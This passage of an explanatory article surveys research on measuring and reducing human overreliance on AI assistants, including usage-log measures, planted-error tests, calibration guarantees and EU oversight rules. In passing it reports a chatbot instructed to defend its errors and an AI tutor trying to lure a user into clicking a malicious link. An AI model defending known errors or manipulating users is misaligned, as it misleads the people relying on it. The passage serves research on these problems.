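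The monitor calculates how far the prediction is from breaking the requirement, in the worst case and in the best. Suppose a value must always be at least 70, and its predicted range is 60 to 80 at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one. Subtracting 70 gives margins of −10 to +10 and then −30 to −5. Because the requirement must hold at both moments, the monitor uses the lower of the two worst cases and the lower of the two best cases. The result is −30 to −5, so even the best case breaks the requirement. If the result had been −10 to +10, the requirement might or might not have held.

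The pump responds to the worst case. It stops background insulin if glucose could fall below 50, and cuts it by 20% if glucose could fall to between 50 and 70. It raises background insulin by 20% if glucose could rise above 180, and by 50% if glucose could rise above 250. It can also give the insulin for a meal up to 45 minutes early, unless glucose is low or could become low.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on 30 virtual patients in a simulator. They compared its warnings with those of a monitor that used only the average prediction, and its insulin control with that of the simulator's standard controller.

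| Virtual patients | Average warning before a hazard: average prediction only | Average warning: STL-U | Time in safe range: standard controller | Time in safe range: adapted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 63.6% | 74.8% |

Patients in all three groups spent significantly more time in the safe range, but the number of hazards fell significantly only for adults. For adolescents, the STL-U monitor warned earlier than the simpler one but was slightly less accurate overall. Dong and colleagues also tried the method on car-following, where it predicted hard braking and sharp acceleration two seconds ahead. The average number of hazards fell from more than four to about 0.5. The drivers were programs with a cautious or an aggressive style, and neither test involved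 real people's behaviour.

A reliance monitor could work similarly. Suppose it predicts a probability of 0.6 to 0.8 that a user will adopt the next answer unchecked, and a probability of 0.05 to 0.20 that the answer will be wrong. If the user is no better at spotting wrong answers than right ones, the chance of adopting an error is between 0.03 and 0.16. With a limit of 0.10, the margin is between −0.06 and +0.07. The worst case exceeds the limit, so the assistant could ask the user to check. But unlike the pump, which has a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes, the monitor would have no sensor to measure whether the assistant's answers are right.

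*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) came closer to monitoring reliance itself. In its online experiment, 116 people looked for potholes with a simulated drone, whose automatic inspection could vary in reliability with the weather. A program tracked how people relied on the automatic inspection and prompted them to reconsider when their trust seemed wrong. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, these prompts improved trust and team performance. A later system, Pred-RC, predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine and uses that prediction to decide when to show them the machine's confidence.

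To detect misplaced trust, a monitor needs information about whether the person or the AI system would do better at the task. Experimenters can build this information into a simulator. For an AI assistant used by a lawyer, someone would have to use decisions with known answers to estimate which of the two would do better, and update that estimate as either changed.

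## What can usage logs show when nobody knows the right answer?

Most conversations with an assistant leave no record of what the user thought beforehand, and many have no agreed right answer, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several substitutes that compare how people work or talk with an AI to something easier to observe, such as what they later remember. AI companies have also begun to publish rates from their own usage data.

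### Counting the steps an assistant saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by how much of the work a person hands over to an AI tool. A program records the person's clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots. Language models then divide the recording into steps and pick out the ones that involved AI. For each of these, a model writes the steps that an average person would have needed without AI. If the person took *n* steps and the imagined version has *m*, then

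offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

In one example, a developer accepted an AI's changes to make a web page fit small screens. The model replaced that single step with nine, which included editing the style sheet and testing the page at several widths. A session with this step and nine unaided ones has 10 steps, or 18 after the replacement, so it would score (18 − 10)/18, or 0.44.

The score depends heavily on how finely the model divides the imagined work. In a session of 150 steps, 17 of them with AI, the score is 0.44 if the model replaces each of the 17 with eight steps, but 0.25 if it replaces each with four. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 developers to rate the plausibility of imagined steps from their own sessions, and the developers gave about 85% at least the middle rating. The imagined steps also resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of other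 tasks, but that comparison was about content, not the number of steps.

The main test involved 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p*-value |
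|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Only the offloading score differed between the groups at the 5% significance level. This is some evidence that the score measures reliance, but not that it does so better than the share of code, which nearly tripled under time pressure and narrowly missed significance.

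Padmakumar and colleagues used how well developers understood what they had built to decide when offloading becomes overreliance. Each developer answered ten questions about their own program, such as how it stored its data. A language model graded the answers against the code from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated an average of 0.33 as good enough. The correlation between the offloading score and reaching that level was −0.145, compared with −0.101 for the best rival measure. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about −0.44 to +0.17. The study therefore doesn't establish that people who offload more remember less, let alone that the offloading score predicts memory better than its rival.

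The correlation between the score and recall strengthens to −0.440 when the researchers leave out a cluster of about 30% of the developers, who combined moderate or high offloading with high recall. This figure is misleading because the researchers chose whom to leave out by looking at the same two quantities they were correlating. Even if offloading and recall were evenly spread and unrelated, removing the 30% of people in the corner of the plot where both are high would produce a correlation of about −0.41.

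Padmakumar and colleagues use the remaining developers to set a threshold for overreliance, the score above which recall generally falls below 0.33. They intend it for new users whose recall nobody has measured, but it doesn't apply to people like those in the excluded cluster, which is defined partly by recall.

There are good reasons to judge those developers differently. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described planning back and forth with the AI to avoid being limited to "one line of thinking". The developer with the cluster's highest offloading score, 0.65, still understood the program well enough. By contrast, four of the seven developers with high scores and low recall said they could have done the work themselves and had used AI out of habit or to save time. Some didn't know their own program had certain features. A learner and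 someone who has stopped paying attention can therefore have the same offloading score.

Recall is also an imperfect substitute for correctness. The questions covered how the program worked, but not whether it worked properly. On a similar test, a lawyer who remembered every witness in his brief would get full marks even if some of the witnesses were invented.

### Mouse movements and page switches

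In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in much simpler events. They had 77 people use a chatbot to rank items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, switches between pages and pauses of more than three seconds.

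The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 for the article and 20 for the trip. A participant's overreliance score was the share of these errors that remained in their final text. For the ranking task, the score was based on how much further participants' rankings were from an expert's with the chatbot than without it. The researchers hoped to find behaviour that could indicate overreliance in conversations where nobody knows what the errors are.

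Software cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar windows, which produced 154 clusters. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in two separate parts of the data. Eighteen of these had unusually high or low scores, and the researchers used them to describe five patterns:

- **Copying.** When planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
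- **Reading first.** Some people with low overreliance began by scrolling through the task before they consulted the chatbot.
- **Switching.** In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for every item, while people with low overreliance read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing.** When summarising, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text. People with low overreliance made small corrections in particular places.
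- **Hesitating.** In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window. This pattern appeared only with high overreliance.

The last pattern is surprising because hesitation looks like a sign of critical thinking. Some of these people did challenge the chatbot, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported being persuaded after disagreeing with its ranking and discussing it. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. If an assistant admitted its mistakes when challenged, the same hesitation might be linked to low overreliance. Anyone using hesitation as a warning sign would therefore have to test it again for each new assistant.

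Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They also gave every window the person's score for the whole task, so the data don't show that anyone missed an error during a particular period of copying. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have led people to copy text to save time, whatever they thought of the chatbot. If the paragraph they copy is correct, copying it is efficient.

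### Overreliance without a wrong answer

When people turn to an AI for comfort, there may be no wrong answer for them to adopt. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, therefore define emotional overreliance by how people use AI companions, chatbots designed for ongoing social and emotional conversation. In their definition, reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They list 14 related behaviours that a reader can identify in a transcript. They list 35 harms separately, so they can examine whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

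The researchers applied the lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika, after excluding pure role-play. Three to five people coded each conversation message by message, and the researchers kept the labels that most coders agreed on. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

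The 63.2% is not a rate of compulsive or exclusive use, as some of the individual behaviours show.

| Behaviour | Times coded | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Claiming that the AI is uniquely able to meet one's needs | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

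Nguyen and colleagues stress that the two most common behaviours aren't harmful in themselves. The behaviours closest to their definition were rare, but compulsive use is hard to see in transcripts. It is more visible in how often people come back, and only 63 of the 130 donors in the wider data set supplied usable timestamps. The behaviours were also very unevenly distributed, with five conversations containing 61% of the messages in which coders found one.

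The link between emotional dependence on the AI and harm is hard to interpret because the two categories overlap. Emotional dependence coincided with a harm 25 times, but in 11 of these the harm was "dependency", so the coders may have counted the same thing twice. Other harms came from the AI's failures. One man told his AI companion that his wife was cheating on him, and was distressed when it responded by asking for his name. His distress is evidence that the reply was bad, but not that he relied on the AI too much.

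The researchers also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14, at least one model reached their standard, an F1 score of 0.70. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) But one in five test messages contained the behaviour being tested, whereas in the full conversations, people claimed that the AI was uniquely able to meet their needs in only about one in 800 of their messages. If a detector found 90% of such claims and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages, 92% of its flags would be correct in the test, but only about 5% would be correct in the full conversations.

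AI companies face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looks for concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users came to 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which would mean at least 1.35 million people if the rate had not changed.

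OpenAI published its estimate of 0.15%, or about 1.2 million of 800 million users, without an error rate. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false positives, so a large part of the 1.2 million could be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of such rare cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

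This figure is compatible with the 63.2% for companions because OpenAI counted ChatGPT users in a given week, most of whom use it for other purposes, and looked for something narrower than sharing one's private life. An earlier study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found that emotional use of ChatGPT was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. The New York Times reported that this research included a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed to these outcomes, but people who are already lonely or distressed may also turn to a chatbot more often.

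### Approvals and incidents

Coding agents make reliance easier to observe because they can ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

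Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and users who approved 97% would be rejecting too many. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger.

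Approval rates can also mislead about experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which these users let the agent run without step-by-step approval more often but also interrupted it more often. Their approvals make them look more reliant on the agent than beginners are, although their interruptions suggest that they supervise it more actively. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems instead.

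Ibrahim and colleagues started from cases where something had already gone wrong. Three language models read the 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and the researchers counted a report as overreliance only if all three models agreed. This gave 147 incidents, or 11%. To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 reports without seeing the models' verdicts. The researcher and the models each found 37 cases of overreliance, but only 26 were the same. (The description of the sample says that the models had labelled 50 of the 100 as overreliance, which doesn't fit these results.)

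These errors could make the count of 147 much too low. The models were wrong about 11 of the 37 reports they labelled as overreliance, and they missed 11 cases among the other 63. If the same rates held for the whole database, about 100 of the 147 would be genuine and the models would have missed about 210 more, for a total of roughly 310. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

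Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't give a rate of overreliance, because the database doesn't include the occasions when people relied on AI and nothing went wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evidence of overreliance is scarce partly because good measures are lacking, and that remaining errors become harder to notice as AI improves. For tasks with no right answer, they propose judging reliance by whether the user achieved their goal, if necessary days or weeks later. This test could be applied to help with a cover letter, but the result would again depend partly on luck, since an applicant with a good letter can lose to a better candidate.

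### Planting errors

Another solution is to plant errors, so that the right answer is known. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, because it measures how often people approved something they should have refused.

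There is still reason for some caution about the result, because Anthropic had an interest in it. The company used it to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

Monitoring ordinary use requires expert checking and a long wait for rare mistakes. Experimenters can avoid both by planting errors, but the planted errors have to resemble the ones the assistant makes by itself. If they are too obvious, people will catch more of them than they would in real use, and if the assistant defends them too persistently, people may catch fewer.

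Appropriate reliance also means accepting good output, so the experimenter has to measure how often people reject it as well as how often they catch planted errors. If the experimenter plants errors often, users also have good reason to rely on the assistant less. For example, if an assistant is right 95% of the time and the experimenter corrupts one answer in 20 at random, its accuracy falls to about 90%.

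The ethical objection is that the researcher deliberately misleads someone who has asked for help. Anthropic limited the harm by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the request never ran a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A law firm could run a similar test by adding a false witness to an AI summary and holding back the brief if the lawyer missed it. But the firm would have to retract the error everywhere it had spread, including in a conversation with the client. Warning lawyers beforehand would make the tests less deceptive, but it would probably also make the lawyers more vigilant than usual.

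The objection is much stronger for AI companions, because a researcher would have to give a lonely user harmful advice to find out whether the user would follow it.

### A claim about many users or a verdict on one

For testers like these as a group, the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But each person saw only one dangerous command. A developer who catches half of such commands would have a 50% chance of approving the one they saw, so one mistaken approval is weak evidence of how often a developer makes that mistake.

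The offloading score is even less suited to judging individuals. Suppose a study of several thousand developers confirmed the correlation of −0.145. A company could then conclude that developers who offload more tend to understand their programs slightly less. But if offloading and recall both followed a bell curve, a manager who assumed that every developer with above-average offloading had below-average recall would be wrong about roughly 45% of them, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

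An inaccurate measure can still be used to compare groups if its errors stay the same. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT and the share of flagged users fell by a third, the change might well have helped, even if many of the flags were false. But that comparison requires a fixed method, and OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools are still developing.

The evidence needed for a verdict on one person also depends on the action that would follow. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a false alarm could disrupt a relationship with an AI that the user finds supportive, while a missed case could leave someone without help. They argue that more intrusive interventions need stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a high-stakes one. For example, a company would need much stronger evidence to restrict a user's access than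 an AI companion would need to start asking for the user's own view before giving advice.

### What the logs reveal about people

These measures also differ in how much private information they require. Researchers need screenshots of a person's work to calculate an offloading score, and a lawyer's screenshots would include confidential documents. Most of the events Liu and colleagues recorded, such as the number of keys pressed or the length of a pasted passage, are less revealing, although the researchers also read some of the questions participants typed.

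Companion transcripts are even more sensitive. They contain details about partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues ran their language models locally to avoid sending the conversations to outside companies. The researchers warn that monitoring for emotional overreliance could become a form of surveillance, and that a company could use signs of dependence to keep people engaged. Asking for consent helps, but the people who agree may not be representative. Of the 303 companion users in the original survey, only 167 agreed to donate their conversations.

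Group statistics can require less intrusion than judgments about individuals. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people with methods it describes as privacy-preserving. But to judge whether one person's use has become compulsive, a company would have to link that person's conversations over weeks or months and keep the record. This would be the most intrusive kind of logging, and the evidence for such judgments is also the weakest.

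## Which part of the requirement can the AI system itself be held to?

Reliance is something a person does, so appropriate reliance cannot be a property of an AI system in the way that an error rate is. The developer of an assistant decides what it displays, which affects whether a lawyer reads the trial transcript but doesn't determine it.

Few things work safely however people use them. Engineers can deal with this by writing an assume-guarantee specification, which states what a system will do if its surroundings behave in a certain way. For a bridge with a 40-tonne limit on lorries, the assumption is that no heavier lorry crosses, and the guarantee is that the bridge will hold. If a 60-tonne lorry brings it down, the bridge has still met its specification. For an AI assistant, the assumption would describe how users respond to what they see, and the guarantee would specify how often the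 answers they rely on are right.

### A guarantee with a condition

Suppose an assistant labels each answer with a probability that it is right. The labels are accurate to within *e* if, among all answers with the same label, the share of right answers differs from the label by at most *e*. If the labels meet this standard and the user relies only on answers labelled *c* or higher, the answers they rely on should be right with probability at least *c* − *e*. With *c* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.03, that probability is at least 87%.

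This conclusion needs a proviso, which is that the user's choice carries no further information about errors. In other words, among answers with the same label, the ones the user relies on are right as often as the rest. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Sort the relied-on answers by label. By the proviso, the share of right answers in each group is the same as for all answers with that label.
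2. Since the labels are accurate to within *e*, this share is at least the label minus *e*.
3. Since the user relies only on labels of *c* or higher, the share is at least *c* − *e* in every group, and therefore also overall.

In symbols, with *l* for the label:

P(right | relied on) = Σ P(*l* | relied on) × P(right | *l*) ≥ Σ P(*l* | relied on) × (*l* − *e*) ≥ *c* − *e*

A developer can measure *e* without any users, by testing the assistant on questions with known answers, so a regulator could hold the system to it. The user chooses the threshold *c*. The proviso depends on both the assistant and the user. If the user is good at spotting errors, the answers they rely on will be right more often than the labels suggest, and more often than the guarantee requires. The guarantee can fail if the user tends to rely on the worse answers among those with the same label.

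The guarantee also depends on exactly how the labels' accuracy is defined. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses a standard definition that lets the labels be wrong by any amount in a share *e* of cases. If *e* is 0.05 and the user relies on half of all answers, these exceptions could make up a tenth of the answers relied on. In the worst case, all of those exceptions are wrong answers, and with *c* = 0.90 the guarantee falls from 85% to 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%.

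### Labels that mislead when the user disagrees

The proviso fails in the invented data set of 1,000 decisions. The table shows how often the assistant is right.

| Confidence label | All answers | User's first answer agrees | User's first answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 620/700 (88.6%) | 450/500 (90.0%) | 170/200 (85.0%) |
| Low | 180/300 (60.0%) | 140/180 (77.8%) | 40/120 (33.3%) |

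If the assistant showed "89%" and "60%" instead of "high" and "low", both figures would be accurate to within half a percentage point. But a user who disagreed with an answer labelled 60% might take the label at face value and switch to that answer, and would then be wrong two times in three. The difference between the label and the assistant's accuracy when the user disagrees is smaller for the 89% label.

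The low label is misleading because it doesn't account for the user's disagreement. It is an average that includes the 180 answers on which the user had nothing to decide, and the assistant did much better on those.

The developer could correct this by showing four figures instead of two, one for each combination of label and agreement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a general version, multicalibration, which makes the labels accurate at each level of the user's confidence. The assistant then has to ask for the user's answer before it displays a label, and asking first risks changing the user's behaviour, as in the two-answer experiments.

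In the invented data, a user can at least learn a simple rule, because the high label is more reliable than the low one whether or not the user agrees. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that users cannot always learn such a rule, even when the labels are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a doctor is either doubtful or confident that a treatment will help, and an AI puts the chance at 40% or 60%. The table gives invented results for 100 patients in each combination.

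| | AI's figure is 40% | AI's figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor doubtful** | 55 benefit | 40 benefit |
| **Doctor confident** | 25 benefit | 80 benefit |

The AI's figures are exactly right on average. The doctor's confidence is also a slight guide, since treatment benefits 105 of the 200 patients the doctor is confident about and 95 of the 200 the doctor is doubtful about. The best policy is to treat when the doctor is confident and the AI's figure is 60%, or when the doctor is doubtful and the figure is 40%. This is the right decision for 270 of the 400 patients, but it requires a doubtful doctor to treat at 40% and refuse at 60%. A sensible doctor, who becomes more willing to treat as the AI's figure or their own confidence rises, makes the right decision for at most 260.

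Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence "aligned" with the user's when higher confidence from either the AI or the user never means a lower chance of success. A sensible policy can then be the best one. They also prove that, if a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none, an alignment error of *a* lowers the score by at most 2.5*a* points per decision. This guarantee is weak, because an error of 0.1 could lower the score by up to a quarter of a point.

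*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the effect of alignment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a program drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card, saw the AI's probability that it was red, and could then change their guess. The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated for every group. For one group, the researchers skewed the selection of visible cards so that, among piles with the same AI probability, participants tended to see more red cards when the pile contained fewer.

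When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the skewed group. Recalibrating the AI's figures for the skewed group with data from 302 participants raised the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds in which the first guess was already the best.

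A recalibrated label may also become outdated, because it can change the user it was designed for. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. As a result, some participants became worse at judging their own accuracy, mostly through overconfidence. They then adopted the AI's right answers less often.

### Taking the choice away from the user

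A developer can ensure the assumption holds by writing it into the software. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. An AI and a pool of human raters judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. The researchers then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and the raters' verdict on the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, because the raters were right on 71.3% of those 280 and the AI on only 60.5%.

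In this arrangement, the program always follows the rule "rely only above *c*". The proviso holds too, because nobody chooses among the answers above the threshold. A regulator could therefore hold the system to the whole guarantee. In the invented data, using the assistant's answer for every high label and the user's own for every low one gives 620 + 220 = 840 right answers, as many as the rational decision-maker gets.

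The drawback is that nobody looks at the 80 high-confidence answers that are wrong. This would be unacceptable for court filings, where the lawyer is responsible for every citation.

The labels also have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which a small *e* does not ensure. If the invented assistant labelled every answer "80%", its labels could be perfectly accurate but would be useless for dividing up the work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that this kind of division raised accuracy on 952 test questions only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. In tasks that involved spotting another AI's deceptive behaviour, the AI's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance.

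### What the design of an assistant changes

Even if users choose whether to rely on an assistant, its developer can be responsible for how the design influences that choice. Experimenters can measure this influence by showing similar people different versions of the assistant, because any systematic difference in their reliance is then due to the design. The measured influence is a property of the system, but only for the kind of people who took part.

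In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. When Theta's answers had neither an explanation nor links, participants agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones.

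Explanations raised both figures, to 78% and 83%. Sources raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. So only sources clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When participants saw both explanations and sources, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 77%.

The links were real and relevant, which is not always true of an assistant's sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

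Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make the share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This suggests that people notice contradictions. But no right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have made people less likely to agree with right answers.

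Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their fact-checking assistant with no assistance, with about 72 raters for each. On the sentences where the AI had low confidence, only one version helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. That version showed search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results, or two opposing arguments from the AI, did about as well as unaided raters in both cases. The researchers suggest that these raters may have ignored the assistance.

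The successful version hid the AI's verdict, so raters could not adopt it. They relied on evidence the AI had found, which could be sound even when the AI's conclusion was wrong. In a later round, after practice had made unaided raters more accurate, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. A developer who had tested the assistant with beginners would have had to test it again with practiced raters.

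Xu and colleagues tried two other designs on 122 questions where their AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, had low confidence. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations. The other divided each question into subtasks, asked people for help with the subtasks the AI was unsure about, and had the AI combine the results.

The table shows by how many percentage points each design changed the share of correct final answers; "n.s." means "not statistically significant". The last row comes from the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications.

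| Study | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | +11.0 | −4.6 | More acceptance |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | +6.2 (n.s.) | +10.0 | Better discrimination |
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations and search results | +8.0 | +2.5 (n.s.) | Help without harm |
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations, reasoning and verdict | About +15 | Significantly lower | More acceptance |
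| Xu and colleagues | Two likeliest answers | +17.4 | +5.3 (n.s.) | Disputable |
| Xu and colleagues | Subtasks | −7.7 (n.s.) | +1.2 (n.s.) | No clear effect |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate verdicts | +4.9 | −6.1 | More acceptance |

Xu and colleagues see overreliance in the results for the two most likely answers, because people improved significantly only when the AI was right. But Jain and colleagues call the same pattern ideal in their own study, and Jain led both studies. The overreliance reading is supported by the 61% of participants who still adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong, but participants did no worse than people without help, which counts against it.

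Dividing questions into subtasks avoided overreliance but didn't clearly help anyone, and it failed completely on deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a gardener to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants were 61.8% accurate when they saw only the AI's combined verdict and 66.9% accurate when they saw separate verdicts and explanations. With the separate verdicts and explanations, they accepted more of the AI's right advice (77.4% instead of 67.8%), but also more of its wrong advice (64.6% instead of 56.2%). Because the AI was usually right, this greater acceptance was enough to raise accuracy. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had responded in the same way, the separate verdicts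 and explanations would have lowered their accuracy by about one point. A developer who tests such a design with a good model cannot assume that it will also help with a worse one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this requirement as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14(4) also requires the provider to enable them to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

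According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

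The clause on automation bias concerns whether overseers can be aware of the bias, and sets no limit on how often users may adopt wrong output. A provider might try to meet it with a warning and a page in the manual. But awareness may not prevent overreliance. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the assistant's information could be misleading and its verdicts wrong, yet the raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

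Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. At the most demanding level, overseers must step in when the output is wrong and trust the system when it works well, which is appropriate reliance in both cases. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, leaving people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so.

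### From a requirement to a checklist

Organisations often turn such requirements into lists of questions. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) offer a list to train engineers and ethics reviewers, based on an assessment list by an EU expert group. One question is whether measures are in place to prevent users from "becoming overly reliant" on the system's outputs. An accompanying list of possible measures includes showing confidence scores with the AI's suggestions and checking human moderators for bias and over-reliance.

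A reviewer can answer the checklist question by reading the project's documents, but finding out whether a measure works requires comparing users who have it with users who don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but participants still agreed with more than two thirds of them. A reviewer could correctly mark a system with such sources as having a measure against overreliance, even while most of its users adopted its errors.

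The evidence for displaying confidence scores is also mixed. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, even though the AI's confidence was never above 62%. For raters who saw the verdict alone, the drop was not significant. The scores did not prevent the drop, though this doesn't prove that they caused it.

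Prégent and Grinbaum present their list as a starting point for discussion and acknowledge the criticism that checklists encourage a "tick-box" approach. They tried the training in 11 sessions but did not measure what participants learned.

### Meeting a target by discouraging use

A regulator could instead set a numerical target, but a target that limits only one kind of error is easy to meet in a way that lowers users' overall accuracy. Suppose users may give up at most 20% of their right answers when the assistant contradicts them. The invented user gives up 50%, or 55 of 110. The developer then adds an alarming warning to every answer, which makes the user much less willing to switch. The user now gives up only 22 right answers, which meets the target, but also adopts only 59 of the assistant's 210 corrections, down from 147. Their final accuracy falls from 79.2% to 73.7%.

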